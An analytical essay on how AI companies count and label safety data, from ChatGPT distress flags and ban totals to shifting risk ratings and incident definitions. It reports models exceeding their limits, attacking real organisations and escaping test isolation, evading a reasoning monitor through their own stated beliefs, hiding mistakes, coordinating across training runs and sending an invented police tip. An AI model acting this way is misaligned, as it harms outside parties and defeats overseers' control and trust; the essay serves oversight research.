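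OpenAI acknowledges that false positives are a problem when a harm is this rare. But it doesn't publish the system's precision or recall, which can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the system finds 80% of the users who show explicit signs and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, an observed share of 0.15% then means a true share of about 0.13%. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% instead, the true share is about 0.06%. If it never flags anyone wrongly but misses half the real cases, the true share is 0.30%. OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for such errors, but it doesn't describe a correction.

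The share of users flagged each week also depends on how much people use ChatGPT, because each conversation is another chance to be flagged. Suppose each harmless conversation has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a false flag. Among people who have ten such conversations a week, about 0.05% will be falsely flagged. If they start having 20 a week, the share doubles to about 0.10%, although nobody is more distressed. Heavier use can also reveal more real cases, since someone who talks to a chatbot every day has more chances to mention feelings they already had.

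OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were at risk, so their agreement is not a check on the 0.15% figure. Even for the replies, the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many replies were undesirable. If half were, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If only a fifth were, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa between 0.09 and 0.28.

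The company warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies and measurements and as users' behavior changes, and that later figures may not be comparable. It doesn't appear to have published a newer share since October 2025. With only one measurement available, SORT applied the 0.15% share to every week of 2024 and 2025.

A company may also have good reason to make its classifiers more sensitive. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT had failed to block some content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. If a developer counts incidents with the same classifier it uses for blocking, a fix like this will raise the count and make users look worse off, even though the product is safer.

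### How much ChatGPT's replies improved

OpenAI published its user figures alongside a claim that an updated GPT-5 handled these conversations better. It measured the improvement in three ways. Automated systems estimated the change in real traffic, clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations, and an automated test scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. The table gives the fall in the share of bad replies, which for the automated test is derived from the published pass rates. On psychosis and mania, for example, the pass rate rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.

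| Subject | Real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 94% |

All nine figures show an improvement, which is good evidence that the replies got better. The size of the improvement is much less certain. The clinicians compared the update with an older model and counted "undesired" replies, while the other two methods counted replies that didn't fully comply with OpenAI's taxonomies. A reply can fail to comply fully, perhaps by leaving out a helpline number, without a psychiatrist considering it undesirable.

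OpenAI ran both the new model and the previous GPT-5 through the new automated test, which is much stronger evidence than comparing the new model's score with an old score from an old test. But the way OpenAI chose the test conversations could still exaggerate the gap. It picked ones that were likely to produce undesired replies, without specifying which model's failures it went by. If it used the previous GPT-5's failures, the test was biased against that model. A model that fails at random on one conversation in ten will score very badly on a test made up of the conversations it happened to fail, and the next model will score better even if it is no different.

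OpenAI also cautions that the error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic, because the test conversations are unusually hard. The SORT study took its shares of undesired replies from these tests and applied them to every risky conversation, so its estimate of four million badly handled conversations in 2025 is probably too high. The drop it assumed in October 2025, from 20% to 8%, is better supported, because that 60% fall is close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated in real traffic.

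### Tests and real use under one label

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its defenses against biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's blocking classifiers hadn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. A chart of the classifiers' flags on those platforms would have shown zero for those eleven months, whatever the contractors wrote.

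Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent in that period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web gives enough detail to divide them by source.

| Source | Transcripts flagged high risk | Share | Reviewed by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | 63% | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 32% | 30, chosen at random |
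| Everyone else | 62 | 5% | All 62 |

Red-teamers try to get harmful output from a model to find its weaknesses. Their questions about a pathogen can match a criminal's word for word, so Sonnet 5 wasn't necessarily wrong to flag them. The label describes a transcript's content, not why someone wrote it. In the 62 transcripts from neither source, staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of conversations that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

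A trend in such a label would mostly reflect how much testing a company does. If Anthropic had done ten times as much red-teaming, and Sonnet 5 had flagged it at the same rate, the total would have risen from 1,197 to 4,599 without any change in how other people used the models. Doubling the number of transcripts from everyone else, to 124, would have raised the total by only 5%, even though a developer would want to notice that change far more than an increase in testing.

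Dividing the 1,197 high-risk transcripts by the 133 million exchanges doesn't give the share of transcripts that were high-risk, because one transcript can contain many exchanges. The result is nine per million exchanges, but if transcripts averaged five exchanges each, the rate would be 45 per million transcripts. It also isn't clear whether the 133 million exchanges include those of Anthropic's own teams, who produced most of the flagged transcripts.

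Staff reviewed the 62 thoroughly but checked only a small sample of the red-teaming transcripts. If none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts is worrying, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be, at the 95% confidence level. Reading flagged transcripts also can't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic presumably knows which red-teamers in its own exercises were working on biology, so it could roughly estimate the model's sensitivity by checking what share of their transcripts were flagged. However, people paid to attack a model may write more bluntly than others.

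Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. Outsiders have done little to check these numbers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the same report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight.

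### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic also publishes enforcement totals twice a year. It reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million | × 7.9 |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 | × 7.7 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 | × 25 |
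| Child-safety reports | 5,005 pieces of content | 15,079 reports | Units differ |

The eightfold rise in bans may not reflect a rise in harmful use, because the total combines violations of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude. Someone who opens an account from an unsupported country to do homework counts the same as someone who writes malware. If 200,000 of the bans in each period were for harmful use, the total could still have risen eightfold because Anthropic got better at finding accounts in unsupported countries. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown by type of violation, or the number of active accounts needed to calculate a ban rate.

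Appeals give a rough idea of how accurate the bans were. In both periods, appeals came to about 3.5% of bans. The number of bans Anthropic overturned was 3.3% of the number of appeals in the first period and 10.6% in the second, so its bans may have become less accurate as they became more numerous. Anthropic could also have become more lenient or cleared a backlog of older appeals. The 42,000 overturned bans are a minimum for the number of mistakes, since some people who were wrongly banned won't have appealed. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, because people who register accounts in bulk have good reason to open new ones instead of appealing.

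Anthropic changed the unit it uses to count child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. It counted "pieces of content" in 2025 and "reports" in 2026, and the published figure tripled. The number of images also tripled if only the wording changed, but it may have more than tripled if one report can cover several images.

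The newer release is more useful because it also divides the reports by how Anthropic found them. There were 12,614 matches with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, 2,018 new images found by a classifier, and 193 reports of other kinds, such as grooming or trafficking. The first number deserves more trust than the second, because a fingerprint match is usually much more reliable than a classifier's judgment about a new image. The three numbers add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the published total. Perhaps some reports fit none of the three categories, but the page has no explanation.

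It also has no such breakdown for 2025. If fingerprint matches made up the same share that year, they tripled too. If they made up all 5,005, they rose two and a half times and the other categories rose from zero. A rise in matches could mean that more people uploaded known images, that the same people uploaded more of them, or that the collection of known fingerprints grew. An increase in the number of uploaders would call for a very different response from growth in the collection.

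Anthropic describes particular cases of misuse in a separate series. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 through August 2026 and gives each group of attackers a number. A group may use one account or hundreds, so readers can't match these groups with the ban totals. The report also covers only selected cases, so their number doesn't show how common such attacks are. But it includes details that a ban total leaves out, such as how much faster, wider or deeper an attack went because the attackers used AI. For someone designing a defense, a few such descriptions are probably more useful than knowing that the company closed 11.4 million accounts.

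### Misuse by a person or misbehavior by a model

Some incidents are missing from one published series because the company counts them in another. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI uses its language models to find real ChatGPT conversations in which the user becomes upset or frustrated, then to assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, in such conversations as in others.

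One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly intense messages begging another person for money, including a request for a gift card. ChatGPT warned against asking for money but then complied. The judge thought this might be a romance scam. Sheahan explains that if the user went on to mislead someone with the text, OpenAI would treat it as human misuse rather than AI misbehavior, and might act against the user's account. The incident would then count as a policy violation, but probably not as a Model Spec violation unless the user had revealed an intent to scam.

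The case closely resembles the invented one about the former partner. The division makes sense for deciding whom to hold responsible, but it can mislead a developer about what to fix. ChatGPT complied after first objecting, which is a weakness in the model whether or not the user was honest. If the company files the conversation only under misuse, the people who train the model may never see it in their figures.

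In another case, a user wanted prompts that would get past a content filter. ChatGPT promised that its suggestions would work, and they didn't. OpenAI found that the user's aim didn't violate its usage policy, even though the request sounds like policy evasion. It filed the problem under honesty because ChatGPT had promised a result it couldn't guarantee. Someone could therefore miss this conversation by searching the records for attempts to get around rules instead of overconfident answers.

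Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) makes a similar distinction. It assesses the risk that the Claude Mythos Preview model takes harmful actions on its own, and excludes both intentional misuse and "honest mistakes" by the model. So a model that deletes a company's files because it misread an instruction may fall outside the category, while one that deletes them to get around an obstacle falls inside. The company loses its files either way, and an investigator may have only the model's written reasoning to tell the two cases apart.

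### Risk ratings and thresholds that moved

Some published figures are ratings in words, which can be even harder to compare than counts. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) as very low. In April, it rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its misalignment rating to low.

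Anthropic kept its risk rating at "very low" in April, although it said the risk had increased within that range. In August, it raised the rating to "low" to reflect its uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Someone who saw only the ratings would miss the April increase and wouldn't know that the August change mainly reflected uncertainty.

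The gap in the biological filters led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating. Its February report hadn't considered the human feedback platforms. In August the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, though saved copies of the February report still show the old rating. Correcting the old figure is a good response to such an error, because otherwise the series would show a rise when the error was discovered.

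Anthropic also moved a category boundary in the policy behind these ratings. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds updated since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web, it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and Anthropic states that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

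A model that gives an experienced chemist useful advice but can't replace one could therefore be above the threshold in February and below it in August. A chart of how many models had crossed the threshold would then show an improvement that came entirely from the change in wording. The new threshold may well be better, since "significantly help" is vague and could describe a good textbook. But results under the two thresholds aren't comparable, and someone would have to assess the same models under both to find out how much the change mattered.

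Outsiders can at least find out when the rules changed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains the thresholds, took effect on July 8 and includes a changelog, and Anthropic keeps a dated list of updates on its website. The Danish autism researchers needed this kind of record. A dated list of changes to the classifiers behind the ban totals would be just as helpful.

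### New tests for new models

Developers also publish test results. The test, the rules and the grader can all change between models, so these results can be harder to compare than they look, even though the inputs are known.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company changes its tests. A model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks and was using internally failed in new ways that the existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to create new tests. If it had kept only the old tests, its results would have stayed comparable over time but wouldn't have shown the problem.

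When a company changes a test, it needs to run the old model on the new version to compare models fairly. Suppose an old model passed 95% of an easy test and a new one passes 90% of a harder test. The new model looks worse, but it is better if the old model passes only 80% of the harder test. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for the mental-health update. For most other published scores, a reader has to check whether the older model's score comes from a new run or an old document.

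A model's score on the same questions can change if the rules it is tested against change. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as changing in response to feedback and new cases. If an update required chatbots to ask before deleting a file, a model that deletes files without asking would go from passing to failing, even though its behavior hadn't changed.

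Replacing the model that judges conversations has a similar effect. Sheahan compared three OpenAI models as judges of misbehavior in conversations, and GPT-5 did best, followed by o3 and then o1. The better judges improved largely by finding more of the real problems. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, wasn't capable enough for the task. A developer that upgraded its judge would therefore see recorded misbehavior rise, and might blame a newly released chatbot unless it also ran the new judge on old conversations. Problem conversations were much more common in Sheahan's test set than in normal use, so a larger share of a judge's flags would be wrong in real traffic than on the test.

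Summaries can also hide changes in individual categories. In the June 2026 system card (the document that reports a model's test results) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic concludes that the models generally perform about as well as earlier ones on prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. In the same passage, it reports some regressions in responses to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. Both statements can be true because a decline in one category barely changes the overall result if most of the others stay the same. Someone who works on suicide prevention would learn more from the second statement.

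Test results also stop being informative when models score too high. OpenAI designs its mental-health tests to be hard enough that its models don't yet pass everything, but the updated GPT-5 already scored between 91% and 97%. Halving the remaining failures on emotional reliance would raise that score by only 1.5 percentage points. As scores approach 100%, OpenAI will need harder test conversations, and each new set will again make scores incomparable with earlier ones unless the company retests its older models.

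OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or models actively look for bad behavior. Their numbers aren't interchangeable. A fixed test can compare two models on failures somebody has already thought of. Monitoring can find new failures, but its counts rise with use and with the quality of the monitor. The number of problems an audit finds depends on how hard and how skillfully the auditors look, so the same model will look worse when a better team audits it.

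Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Members of Transluce, an outside organization that studies the behavior of AI systems, will carry out the assessment at OpenAI. Most of the guard models lacked a manipulation category, so an account of how OpenAI defines manipulation would be useful in itself.

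### What companies leave out

Anthropic says it removes text from its public risk reports if the details would help people misuse its models, or if they are commercially sensitive and would benefit the public too little to justify releasing them. Its technical employees and an internal team that stress-tests the reports can read the full text, and the company asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

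The first reason is strong for withholding a description of how a safeguard failed, but much weaker for withholding a count or an error rate. Publishing a harassment classifier's precision of 60%, for example, would hardly help anyone harass people, and it would let outsiders correct the totals. The second reason is harder to assess from outside, because only the company knows how useful a detail would be to a competitor.

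Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 check its August report against internal messages and documents. A Claude model is hardly an independent reviewer of Claude models, but one of its criticisms was that the company had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

Outside reviewers also face restrictions. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has had the power to request an external review of the risk reports, but it hadn't done so when the August report came out.

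Companies that publish the most can look the worst. Anthropic says it disclosed the gap in its filters partly so that other developers would check for the same problem, and The Next Web notes that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking companies by disclosed failures would put Anthropic near the bottom and give a perfect score to a company that had never checked its safeguards for failures.

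## Incidents that were reclassified or met one legal definition and not another

Companies' totals rarely show how a particular event's label was chosen. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed accounts of tests in which their models had broken into other organizations' computers. Anthropic changed its explanation of its cases within six weeks. OpenAI notified European Union authorities of its case, while California officials said the same event fell below the threshold in their law.

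### From operational failure to misalignment

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude attacked real organizations during such exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests had left the connection open.

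The three models involved in the incidents responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, recognized that the company was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library. It had written in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

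Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, though it acknowledged that there was no sharp line between the two. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic's main argument was that the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable given their instructions.

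Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those runs. They made the open connection seem less likely to fully explain Anthropic's own incidents, though they don't prove that Anthropic's label for those incidents was wrong, because the tests were different.

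By August 31, Anthropic had attributed the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to achieve a narrow goal.

On September 9, Anthropic described both issues as misalignment, calling them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also withdrew part of its July argument, saying it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

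The new assessment relied on experiments as well as a closer reading of the transcripts. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. In another, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model single results from the incident without the preceding context. Those copies were much more likely to conclude that they were looking at a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the signs, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of a task. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, but found only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

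These results support the new label much better for Mythos 5 than for the other models. Opus 4.7 never denied that its target was real. It assumed it had permission to attack, and it attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that it did not have permission. By then, Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but had assessed it only briefly. That model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, which sounds like a second operational fault.

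The operational explanation was at least partly true. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been sealed off as intended. An analyst can correctly blame either the model or its surroundings, as with the agent in Ezell and colleagues' example, which obeyed hidden instructions on a web page.

### What Anthropic fixed under each label

The table sets out the main lessons and fixes that Anthropic attached to each explanation.

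| Date | Explanation | Lessons | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Closer to an operational failure | Tests need the same security as other systems; instructions should state what is in scope | More monitoring, better investigation tools, stricter checks on vendors; also more training |
| August 31 | Operational failure and alignment issues | One layer of protection was too few; flawed training tasks may encourage harmful behavior | Automatic blocking, stronger isolation, rules for testing partners; closer review of training tasks |
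| September 9 | Misalignment, with a misconfiguration that let it do harm | A model's stated belief is weak evidence; earlier tests had missed the problem | New tests before release, more alignment training, monitors that are harder to mislead |

Some work on alignment would have followed even if Anthropic had kept the July label. In July, when it still favored the operational explanation, Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior and that it would focus more training on this. It was also already discussing an independent review with METR.

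Some of the work on training began before the incidents were discovered. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month from April, after finding that it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as rewards that a model could get by cheating. It later suggested that the flaws it hadn't removed might have contributed to the incidents. Someone who read only the August post could easily think that the new explanation had prompted a repair that began months earlier.

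The new explanation had its clearest effect on monitoring. Anthropic tested whether its latest monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One that reads a model's written reasoning after a run would have caught two of them but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The July analysis had also failed by relying on the model's own account. An investigator looking only for a network fault would have had little reason to run this test, and might even have relied on such a monitor, since closer monitoring of transcripts was one of the July fixes.

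The experiments also suggest that clearer instructions may help with some models more than others. In July, Anthropic thought it likely that Claude wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. It now asks its testing partners to state this, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording still applies if someone leaves a connection open. Clearer instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which responded to clues about permission. It's less certain that they would have stopped Mythos 5, which kept going as the signs of real harm became clearer.

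One well-documented case can prove that a label can redirect an inquiry, but not how often this happens. Here, the investigation also changed the label. Anthropic reexamined these incidents because they were serious and public. Most incidents are never reexamined, so a mistaken first label stays in the records unnoticed. To estimate how common such mistakes are, someone would have to reinvestigate a random sample of closed cases.

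A corrected label can also be slow to reach other people's records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September assessment, still attributes the incidents to the misconfigured environment and says the model believed what it had been told. Both claims come from the July account, and Anthropic had just withdrawn the one about belief. A careful annotator using this article could easily have recorded the old cause.

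### Three incidents or six runs, then four or seven

The number of incidents depends on what is counted. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It reported three incidents, one for each organization whose systems Claude had entered. These involved six runs, because four had attacked the same company. A count of affected machines would have been higher still, because 15 real systems installed the package that Mythos 5 had published.

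In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included the fourth incident. That brought the total number of runs to seven and moved the earliest known case from April to January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, including training runs. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

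| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Runs involved as a share of the search | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 69 million |

The number of incidents rose by a third while the apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,900. Neither change is evidence about Claude's behavior. The count rose because Anthropic found an old case, and the rate fell because most of the added transcripts had little chance of containing such an attack. Transcripts and runs are also not quite the same unit, since the larger set includes logs from subagents, the helpers a model starts during a task. In AISI's test, the rate was 21% (nine runs in 43), nearly 5,000 times the July rate. But AISI's figure is for one evaluation that deliberately allowed internet access, while Anthropic's covers every run in which access was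 possible, so the gap doesn't show that AISI's version of the model was that much more dangerous.

The change of label alone would have distorted a chart of causes. If a developer's log allowed only one cause per incident, it would have shown three operational failures and no cases of misalignment in July. After the September revision, it would have shown no operational failures and four cases of misalignment, including one that Anthropic had barely examined. A manager might then think that the security team had solved its problem just as the models got worse. Allowing two causes per incident would have avoided most of this distortion.

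With so few incidents, the pattern among them was misleading. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. It thought this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later restarted the newest model from points in its transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

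Repeated tests are better evidence of a trend. In a simulated exercise modeled on the incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic used the same tests for each model, which makes the improvement believable. The 30% is harder to interpret because the models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the exercise was simulated.

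### The Hugging Face incident under three laws

Anthropic had started its search because of an incident at OpenAI. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the models accessed a limited amount of private data and that OpenAI called the event its most severe of this kind so far. These models had to defeat a barrier, unlike Claude, which had used a connection that somebody left open.

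Whether an event counts as a reportable incident depends on the law. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the term "critical safety incident". New York's legislature amended its act, and its definition now closely follows California's.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
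| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Much the same as California |
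| Deadline | Depends on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| In force in July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, from January 1, 2027 |

California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below their threshold, and the wording of SB 53 makes it easy to see why. Under the law, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody died or was injured in this one. A model's deception can also count, but only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models got past its controls, but that isn't obviously the same as deceiving the company, and it happened during a test of their ability to attack computers.

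The European rules could more easily cover an event like this one. Under them, an AI system can cause a serious incident "directly or indirectly", and access to private data may breach obligations that protect people's rights. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of the event. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but that doesn't prove the event met the legal definition, since a company may report a doubtful case to be safe.

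The same event would therefore appear in some official registers for 2026 and not in others. The EU's AI Office would have a notification, but the public wouldn't see it, because reports under the code go only to the AI Office and national authorities. California's Office of Emergency Services would have no critical safety incident to record, so the yearly summaries it must publish from 2027, which omit company names, wouldn't include the event. New York would have no record because its law wasn't yet in force. AIID would probably include the incident, since its definition doesn't require injuries.

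Adding up these registers would make no sense, and comparing them would be worse because one European notification and no Californian incident could suggest that the problem was in Europe, although OpenAI is based in San Francisco. New York's figures will start in January 2027, with an obvious break in series. If a similar event happened that month, New York's register would probably still be empty because the amended definition has the same high threshold as California's.

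The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a critical failure of technical controls or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The Hugging Face incident would have been much more likely to qualify under that wording. The amendments narrowed the category before anyone had filed a report, so they didn't disrupt an existing series of reports, but they did determine which events the new series will leave out.

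A high threshold is reasonable for an emergency office, which might miss a report that called for an immediate response if it had to read about every misbehaving model. But a count built for emergencies is a poor measure of whether dangerous behavior is becoming more common, because it leaves out the events without injuries that could give a warning. OpenAI told the public about this incident anyway, so California's empty register did little damage. An empty register would matter more if a company preferred not to publicize an event.

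### How the two companies sort misbehavior

OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary reports don't use the legal categories. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports about its own models. The framework covers behavior such as new ways for models to act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorted a different set of events into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's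 limits.

OpenAI's examples describe how a model relates to the people and models around it, while Anthropic's groups describe particular actions. The table applies both to some of the published cases.

| Case | OpenAI's examples | Anthropic's groups |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models passed messages between training runs | Coordinating with other models | None |
| OpenAI: a model in training aimed to hide mistakes and invent missing data | Perhaps evading oversight | None |
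| OpenAI: a model used a leaked access key | Acting without authorization | Restricted data |
| Anthropic: Claude sent police an invented tip | Acting without authorization | Sensitive form |
| Anthropic: Claude searched a state database without paying | Acting without authorization | Restricted data |

All four of Anthropic's groups would fit under "acting without authorization", and at least two of OpenAI's cases fit none of Anthropic's groups. Anyone merging the two sets would have to use a category so broad that it covers nearly everything, or leave some cases out. Anthropic's groups describe what it had found so far, and it doesn't present them as a permanent taxonomy. Its next report may need others.

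The headlines also count different things. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, correctly explains that Anthropic described four categories of action without giving the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs involved. But the headline presents the four categories as four workarounds. A reader who compared it with the headlines about OpenAI's "six incidents" would be comparing categories of unknown size with individual reports.

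OpenAI's six reports also vary in how many events they cover. One covers 27 of a model's notes to itself, into which it had inserted unauthorized instructions. Another covers uploads of files to public websites on two occasions. Counting each note and each occasion separately would raise the total from six to at least 33. Constantin (2026) points out in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involve unreleased research models or training runs. They are therefore weak evidence of how often the public encounters such behavior.

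The dates are also ambiguous. OpenAI says the six reports cover behavior it had observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed the behavior long after it happened. A chart would then put some of these cases in 2025 if it used the date of occurrence, but all of them in 2026 if it used the date of discovery.

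OpenAI's publication rules, which sort cases into three tracks, will affect when later reports appear. Cases that are ready for disclosure should appear within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially ones that involve other organizations, take longer. An analyst who counts reports soon after a quarter ends will therefore find the simple cases but miss some of the most serious. In Anthropic's October review, by contrast, the company first looked for incidents as severe as its earlier ones, found none, and only then searched for milder cases, according to Rijo. The published number of misbehaviors can therefore rise because a company has finished looking for the worst ones and started looking for milder ones.

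The two companies' terms also differ in what they imply about cause. OpenAI calls its cases misalignment, while the title of Anthropic's October report refers to "unintended model actions", which leaves the cause open. That may be the safer choice for an early report, given what happened to Anthropic's July label. But OpenAI doesn't blame the models alone. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents came from both insufficient security controls and models that had improved faster than expected. A chart of causes based on the two companies' titles would show a difference that is mostly absent from their explanations.

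A company can also have several incident procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate process for investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them externally, and it lists "cyber offense" and "loss of control" as different risks. The Hugging Face incident could plausibly fall under both risks. It could also appear in both OpenAI's account of misalignment and a regulator's files, so an analyst might count it twice.

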